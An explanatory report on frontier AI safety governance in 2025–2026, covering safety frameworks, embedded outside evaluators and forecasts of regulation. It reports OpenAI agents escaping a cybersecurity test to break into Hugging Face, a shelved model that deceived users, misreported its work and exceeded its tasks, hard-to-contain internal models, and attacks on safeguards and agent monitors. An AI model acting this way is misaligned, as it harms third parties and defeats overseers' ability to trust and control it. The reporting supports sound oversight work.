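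These triggers first had a visible effect in May 2025, twenty months after the first framework. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger filters. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had to choose between following its framework and selling its product, because both were able to build the safeguards.

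Companies have since loosened several of their more demanding promises. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. A critic objected in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that some of the new wording committed the company only to "routine" testing, with no firm deadline. A fixed interval also allows more progress between assessments as development speeds up. If the pace doubled, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before.

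In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It had expected governments to help with protections that no single company could provide, such as defences against state hackers, but they had not. In late 2024 Marius Hobbhahn, head of the British testing organisation Apollo Research, had said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, companies can easily persuade themselves to cut safety work "a little bit short" to stay competitive.

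Anthropic's 2026 policy also added regular public risk reports and outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself. The policy now calls for more openness and less restraint than the original. Openness helps only if somebody outside the company can check the reports and act on them.

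### Outside testing and grades

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said its o3 model was tested by METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the British and American institutes.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at deciding which instructions take priority but weaker at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.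 Both companies published unflattering results about themselves, but neither had to delay a model.

Tests before release have a serious gap. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a method that reliably got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but it released the model even though the institute could not properly test the final version. Some developers may not test for such dangers at all. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that when the Chinese company released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation mentioned no safety tests before release. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so users can remove any safeguards.

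The nonprofit METR has gradually gained deeper access to AI companies' internal documents and systems. In October 2025 it published a review of an Anthropic risk report after reading both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). A METR researcher later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

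The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. These grades were slightly higher than five months earlier, when OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C− and two Chinese companies an F. But no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The index rewards policies and disclosure, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more documents. The December grades also predate the models and outside evaluators of 2026.

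### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated, but they had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident.

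On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and proposed, as a first step, that outside evaluators work inside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days after Amodei's proposal, and OpenAI announced four agreements 65 days after it. Governments took at least three months to found each of their new AI bodies.

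| Evaluator | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
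| METR at OpenAI | First phase of a planned series | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records | Own conclusions, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests | Own report, but nothing about internal-only models |
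| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | Training runs and model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished evidence and publish their conclusions. The METR team has Anthropic laptops and office space, and the company encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR researchers on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

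Anthropic grants employee-level access only to METR, the sole evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

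OpenAI's terms are much tighter. Apollo's researchers can use what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the researchers can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to disclose restrictions an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will give its full findings, including those it cannot publish, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

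Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Nightingale's researchers also think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

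In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of groups but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the most important omission, since published commitments mean little if nobody can tell when a company breaks them. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to notice violations, because it can publish assessments of the company's practices.

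Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR, one of the evaluators, works at Anthropic's invitation. METR accepts no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

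Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, about two and a half times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. If they invest this much, the best-funded scrutiny of a leading developer will come from a firm that the developer chose and pays.

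### Whether commitments change behaviour

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. The model also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

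One improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra was that it was less likely to quit before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but still respects limits. Training that makes an agent more useful may therefore make it less safe, and OpenAI gave up some usefulness for safety.

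No law forced OpenAI to shelve the model, so the decision is evidence that a company's own standards can change what it does. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and the company was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in. California's attorney general later sued it over that incident and about 80 others, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short. Jain described the high bar as one for models released to users, which leaves open how OpenAI may use a model internally. OpenAI's temporary halt to training its top models on tasks with external tools, the week before, dealt more directly with the danger from models inside the company.

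Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company meets if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had examined Anthropic's earlier case about this risk, using five passages missing from its public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

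Five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met, METR published its estimate that the company's development had roughly doubled in speed. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. This outside scrutiny may have prompted the declaration, though the timing alone can't prove it. A cautious policy should lead a company to declare a threshold met before the evidence is conclusive, as Anthropic did. However, a change in how Anthropic trains or uses its next models would be much stronger evidence of restraint than this admission.

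On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

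OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Axios's account comes from employees whose views outsiders cannot easily check, but both companies took the concern seriously in their responses. If the account is accurate, safety standards are already keeping some models from the public, but the companies are still building those models, which may help train stronger ones.

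Most frameworks and government tests focus on the decision to release a model, so they would miss this danger. The evaluators inside the companies are the main exception, but Transluce has agreed not to publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models.

### Why slowing down together is harder

OpenAI can relax its requirements when a competitor is careless. This limits what it can lose by being careful alone, but it also means that one careless company can weaken the standards of others. If several companies slowed down together, each would lose less than if it slowed down alone.

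American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to delay their products. A company can delay its own product whenever it likes, but competitors who agree to delay theirs may be restricting supply, much as a cartel does. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

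On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers must show that an agreement existed, and courts don't usually infer one from competitors' similar statements alone. But even a weak case can discourage companies from discussing limits, because their emails and meetings may become evidence.

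Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver, and sharing test methods or incident reports doesn't reduce what anyone sells. An agreement to cap training or postpone releases needs more legal protection because it reduces what companies sell.

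Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies that want to share safety information, but it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing over an agreed pause, because regulators cannot bind the courts.

The government can already offer stronger protection under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement the government has approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, and had an agreement in force within about five months of the national emergency declaration. A similar agreement on AI could come much sooner than a new law, but it would still depend on an administration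 that wanted companies to slow down, and it would not cover Chinese developers.

### Whether AI can speed up safety work

Developers may also hope to build safety capacity faster by having AI do the research. In an August 2026 study at Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, reports that the agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

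That is a strong result for problems people already know how to measure. An agent can try many methods, score each one and keep the best. The hardest safety problems lack a reliable score, partly because models can often recognise a test. Success with small models also may not carry over to the much larger models that worry employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a different skill in *TASTE* by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. They estimated that human experts would agree 77% of the time, and guessing would average 50%. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model may have had almost no skill at this task.

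When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). The small sample makes it hard to tell whether models have become worse, but they show no sign of improvement, even though they advanced rapidly in mathematics over the same period. The labels are also an imperfect standard, because human experts disagree about nearly a quarter of the pairs and some proposals they dislike may turn out well.

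AI's weak judgement limits how much it can speed up safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a project's time goes into running experiments and half into choosing and judging them. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast but people still do all the choosing and judging, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Making the experiments a hundred times as fast would raise this only to just under 2.

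If safety research speeds up by less than the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, it will fall further behind even as it accelerates. Developers could reduce the gap by hiring more people to judge research or giving safety teams a larger share of their computing power, and neither step requires an agreement with a competitor.

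## What panels, surveys and prediction sites expect of AI institutions

Most of what governments and companies have built since 2023 is voluntary, untested or both. Expert panels and prediction sites give probabilities for named events that might come next, such as a treaty by 2030. Surveys of diplomats, officials and researchers mostly record opinions, for example on whether institutions are keeping up with AI. The share of respondents who call a treaty likely is not the group's estimate of its probability. If 28% call it likely, the other 72% might all put the chance at 40%, or all at zero.

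### When a government will first restrict a release

The most direct forecast of government action comes from LEAP, the ongoing survey of experts and superforecasters. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

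The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not count, because the models had already been released and the question requires a government to restrict the release itself. The same order issued four days earlier, before Anthropic released Fable 5, would probably have counted, and an event that the median expert expected around 2030 would have happened in 2026.

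OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a harder case, which the institute said it would watch. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes a government decision to restrict access to the model, while OpenAI said it limited the first release at the government's request. Whether this counts depends on whether a restriction must be a legal order or can be a request that a company chooses to follow.

Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the EU's new enforcement powers, due that August, were the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether companies may release it. Both groups have since gained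 some evidence. The EU's powers took effect on schedule, and the European Commission reportedly plans to investigate two developers. But when GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests, OpenAI shelved it without a government order.

A 50% chance over about four and a half years works out to about 14% a year, close to the 12% a year at which policy changed on the American lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. But any one of three governments could satisfy the LEAP question. If they acted independently and were equally likely to act, each would have only about a 5% chance a year. This looks too low now that the Commission can restrict models and the US government has shown it will cut off access to one within days.

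The panel expects such a restriction to come well before AGI. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's previous wave imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, compared with a 75% chance of a restriction by 2034. But blocking one release is a small part of adequate safety capacity, because a government could delay a single model for a few weeks and still have no way to inspect the next one.

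### Whether the panel expects a disaster first

The same wave included a forecast of the first AI-driven event to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. Assuming it happens, the experts put the chance at 25% by 2031 and 50% by 2035, which works out to about 16% and 31% overall.

These figures suggest the panel thinks a single government can restrict a model without waiting for a disaster. Even if every such disaster led to a restriction, disasters could account for only about 16 of the 50 percentage points that the panel gives to a restriction by 2030. The other 34 or more must come from governments acting without one. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the gap is wide. Wilkinson and colleagues' argument about crises concerns binding global rules, which need many more governments to agree.

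LEAP's panellists also forecast the chance, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median expert puts it at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything so large could happen.

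Rapid progress could also change the governments that would have to respond. In that scenario, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. People who gave higher forecasts argued that AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's first surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and half from disagreement between experts. So although the median date for a restriction is 2030, the panel probably includes some experts who expect one very soon and others who think it may take decades.

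### Treaties and new organisations

Metaculus, an online platform, combines its users' probability estimates into a community forecast. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In October 2024, users gave a 20% chance that the two countries would be party to such a treaty by 2030. A year later they gave it 16%, according to a list of questions displayed beside RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* (2023).

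Prediction-site users have also forecast whether new organisations will be created. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* requires at least three G7 countries to take part. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) concerns a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would oversee transformative AI. A user called sandman (2025) asked about developers' behaviour instead, in *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*.

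| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | October 2024 | Not given | 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 37% by 2040 |
| The same | July 2025 | Not given | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| The same | October 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| New AI safety organisation with at least three G7 countries before 2029 | October 2025 | Not given | 40% |
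| The same | July 2026 | 86 | 35% |
| AI agency like the IAEA before 2030 | February 2025 | 69 | 50% |
| A frontier model released in 2029 without outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities | October 2025 | 49 | 60% |

The treaty forecast of October 2025 implies a 3% to 4% chance of a treaty each year until 2030, but only about 2% a year from 2030 to 2035. Its forecasters seem to think that if the United States and China don't reach an agreement soon, they become less likely to reach one later. Ord's picture of 2035, in which mass unemployment makes strict regulation popular, suggests that an agreement could become more likely instead. There were only 22 forecasters, and the drop after 2030 may also come from their giving little thought to the later date.

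The treaty and G7 forecasts probably both fell because of American politics. Metaculus users list US opposition to AI safety agreements as a main reason to expect no new organisation, and AI-related disasters as a reason to expect one. All the figures in the table predate the autumn 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China, so somewhat higher forecasts would be reasonable today. The forecast for a treaty by 2030 should not be much higher, because no formal talks on one have begun and treaties have rarely taken effect within five years.

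### How the wording changes the answer

The 50% for an agency like the IAEA is hard to reconcile with the 40% for any new AI safety organisation with three G7 members. Such an agency would be difficult to found without three G7 countries, so it should not be more likely than the weaker organisation. The agency question allows one more year, which could add almost ten percentage points, but this would explain the gap only if almost every new organisation were as strong as the IAEA, and no AI body founded since 2023 is nearly that strong.

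Forecasters may have interpreted "like IAEA" loosely enough to count an agency with a similar name but no inspectors. Their forecasts also varied widely, typically from 20% to 65%. A different group answered the other question eight months later, when hopes for international agreement had fallen. The 50% forecast is the most optimistic of these and probably the least reliable guide to whether anyone will inspect AI developers by 2030.

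The Metaculus question on G7 countries has strict membership criteria but doesn't require a body to have much power. A body with a small office and an annual conference could count if it had the right members. China's World AI Cooperation Organization would count only if three G7 countries joined. Metaculus still listed the question as open in July 2026, so the network of national AI institutes, which several G7 governments joined in 2024, had not satisfied it.

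The wording of a forecasting question about a treaty can change when it resolves by years. Metaculus has one question on whether the United States and China will be "party to" an AI treaty and another on whether they will have "signed" one. If both governments signed a treaty but never ratified it, as with the nuclear test ban, the signing question would resolve as yes, while the other could stay open for decades.

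The phrase "controls or monitors" also covers weak agreements. A treaty that required each government to report its largest training runs might count as monitoring even if nobody could check the reports. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, used a much stricter definition in its questionnaire for *AI and the Next Global Order*. To qualify, a treaty had to be in force by 2035, place binding duties on countries that develop or deploy frontier AI, and include verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. Respondents chose from five answers between "very unlikely" and "very likely", so their answers can't be converted into a probability and compared with the one from Metaculus.

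The question from sandman is whether any frontier model will go untested in 2029, so a single exception is enough. A 60% chance of that is compatible with nearly every developer using outside evaluators. The forecast is therefore a poor measure of how common testing will be, but a better measure of danger if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

The people who run a survey can misread its wording. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after critics, including the pseudonymous writer titotal, found an error in how it presented a question that depended on panellists' later judgement. If an expert predicts that 30% of the panel will describe AI progress as rapid, the expert is forecasting other people's opinions, and might personally consider rapid progress almost certain or almost impossible.

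### Foreign policy and security experts

CFR surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Respondents rated how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035, on a scale from fragmented, where each major country has its own competing system, to "fully coherent" (100), where all major countries follow common AI rules with enforcement. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the median answer was 29 and that more than 80% expected governance to be closer to fragmented than coherent.

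Brandt and Segal write in their shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, that only 5% expect domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The other 95% did not all predict failure, because respondents could also choose "neither lagging nor keeping pace". They also had to give a single answer for "different countries", so they could not say that they expected the EU to keep up and the United States to fall behind. Only 237 people completed every section, so the 5% probably represents about a dozen people.

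Respondents were given seven possible events and asked how each would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70% answered that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% answered the same for a binding treaty. The summary also states that more than 70% call an accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents weren't asked that. An expert could think that an accident would have a large effect and still consider it unlikely, or expect governments to reach an agreement without one. The result supports the view that a crisis would help, but it doesn't show that experts think reform has to wait for one.

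When CFR asked who would be behind a binding agreement if one emerged by 2035, the most common answer was the United States and China, through a bilateral deal. Brandt and Segal call this a dim prospect, but it has become a little more likely since June because the two governments have opened a dialogue on AI. Among CFR's respondents, 53% thought a conflict between the two countries would fragment governance further.

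The number of developers who would need to comply is much less certain. In CFR's survey, 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, and 46% expected only a few. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or older expected just a few, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Since 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older, a younger sample might have produced a majority for that view. Agreement would be easier among a few developers, so this split matters more for coordination than most of the questions about governance.

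CFR recruited respondents mainly from its own members, and 84% of those who gave their location were in North America. About three quarters of respondents considered themselves knowledgeable about international relations, but only 39% about AI technology. Their views on what governments will accept therefore deserve more weight than their views on who will be able to build AI.

A second American survey reached people closer to military and intelligence work. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project, but respondents were divided on the trade-off between speed and safety, with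 38% favouring balance, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed.

61% of respondents said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% said it should not. Only 44% rated international coordination effective at preventing catastrophes, the lowest share for any measure listed, while about three quarters rated model testing effective. These answers are consistent, because a person can support seeking an agreement without expecting much from it. The questions also cover different subjects, since a treaty on weapons need not limit the training of civilian models.

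Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that respondents saw no institution able to act on a warning that people were losing control of an AI system. A test came within a week of the survey's close, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next two weeks, members of a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to keep its records. Both requests concerned an incident that was already over, and neither group had a procedure for stopping an AI system while it was out of control.

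### A European Delphi study

Researchers have also used the *Delphi method*, which gathers expert judgement in several rounds. The organisers send each expert the same questionnaire without revealing who else is taking part. They then circulate a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for senior or outspoken people to sway the rest. Organisers use a traditional Delphi to seek a shared forecast, and a Policy Delphi, a version dating from 1970, to bring out disagreements on questions with no single correct answer.

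Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024. They invited 203 experts from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry, and 29 took part. Each expert rated several statements about the future for probability and desirability, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Rated likely or very likely | Rated desirable or very desirable |
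|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% |
| Robust global governance through treaties or international bodies will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach will remain suitable as general-purpose AI improves | 34% | Most rated it neutral or better |

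Eighteen of 21 experts thought global governance desirable, but only 6 of 22 thought it likely. Another eight gave its probability the middle rating, so fewer than half thought it unlikely. Ojanen and colleagues found a similar "desirability-probability gap" for citizen participation in AI policy.

Some of the experts' more practical answers help estimate how long adequate capacity will take. In the second round, 84% rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important to keeping EU rules effective as AI changes. This scored higher than any feature of the law's text, such as a technology-neutral definition of AI. Four fifths disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, although only one of the 19 people in that round came from industry. The experts rated technical standards bodies and international agreements well above the United Nations for global cooperation.

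The researchers asked the experts new questions in the second round, whereas a typical Delphi has them revise their earlier answers, and seven of the 19 participants were new. The percentages therefore show what a small group thought before any exchange of arguments could change their minds, and they are more than two years old. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a larger Delphi, consulted 272 experts on which AI risks are most severe and who should deal with them, but not on how soon anyone will do so.

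### Which policies might matter most

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to estimate which policies would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. They began with four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that would make each world more likely, ranked them, and matched government policies and agreements between companies to the top twenty or so. Small teams of AI specialists, policy experts and experienced forecasters then estimated probabilities.

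The participants gave a 68% chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of transformative AI in 2030, and a 51% chance if governments adopted controls on computer hardware. They counted an actor as being at the forefront if it had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative system. Fewer actors would make an agreement easier to reach and to check.

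A difference of 17 percentage points would be a large effect for one set of policies, but only five or six people answered each question on average, so one unusual answer could move the result. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience. The difference also may not be entirely due to the policies, because governments are more likely to adopt hardware controls in a world where few countries make advanced chips, and such a world would have fewer leading developers even without the controls.

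One team wrote a story about how a lasting pause might come about. In it, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries in 2026, and the United States responds to the scandal by proposing a treaty against training runs above 10²⁸ computing operations. China resists at first, then joins because its access to AI chips depends on it. Inspectors can track new chips and shut them down remotely. The team made the deal easier by assuming that China was at least five years behind. According to the Stanford AI Index figures that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed from 17 points in 2023 to about 3 by 2026. China now needs such a deal less than the team imagined, although it still lacks enough advanced chips.

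### Real and apparent disagreements

The groups agree that AI is moving too fast for most institutions. European policy specialists said so in 2024, as did American diplomats and security officials in 2026. The groups also rank the possible responses in much the same order, with a restriction by one government most likely, a new international body with limited powers less likely, and a binding agreement between the United States and China least likely. This consensus is weaker evidence than it appears, because the groups read the same news and few of their members are Chinese. Forecasts of what Beijing would accept therefore come almost entirely from outsiders. In CFR's survey, 3% of those who gave a location were in East Asia and the Pacific.

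Some of these results seem to conflict only because the questions differed. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030, but a single delayed release would count as one. Only 9% of the Delphi experts thought restrictions likely, but they were asked about severe limits on larger models in general. American practitioners' support for arms control is compatible with the low odds on Metaculus, since the practitioners were asked what their government should do and Metaculus users were predicting what two governments will do.

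The disagreement about AI timelines is harder to explain away. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 63% of practitioners expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032, while LEAP's median date for AGI is 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. LEAP's strict definition explains part of the eighteen-year gap, but probably not all of it. In their latest forecast, Metaculus users gave at most a one-in-four chance to a treaty taking effect in 2035. Such a treaty would come fifteen years before LEAP's median date, but three years after the date by which most of the practitioners expected "AGI-like" systems.

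## How accurate forecasts of institutional change have been

Researchers have scored thousands of forecasts about politics and society, some made 25 years ahead. Few of these concerned new laws or treaties, and forecasts of such rare events are hard to score even after the outcome is known. Metaculus users gave a 16% chance to an AI treaty between the United States and China by 2030, but it is too early to check whether they were right.

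### Why rare reforms are hard to score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

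Suppose that governments adopt 5 of every 100 proposed reforms. A forecaster who always answers 0% is completely wrong about five proposals and exactly right about the other 95, for a score of 5/100, or 0.050. Always answering 5% scores 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475, and always answering 20% scores 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.2² = 0.070. Knowing the exact rate of reform therefore improves the score only slightly over assuming that reform never happens, while overestimating the rate can make the score much worse.

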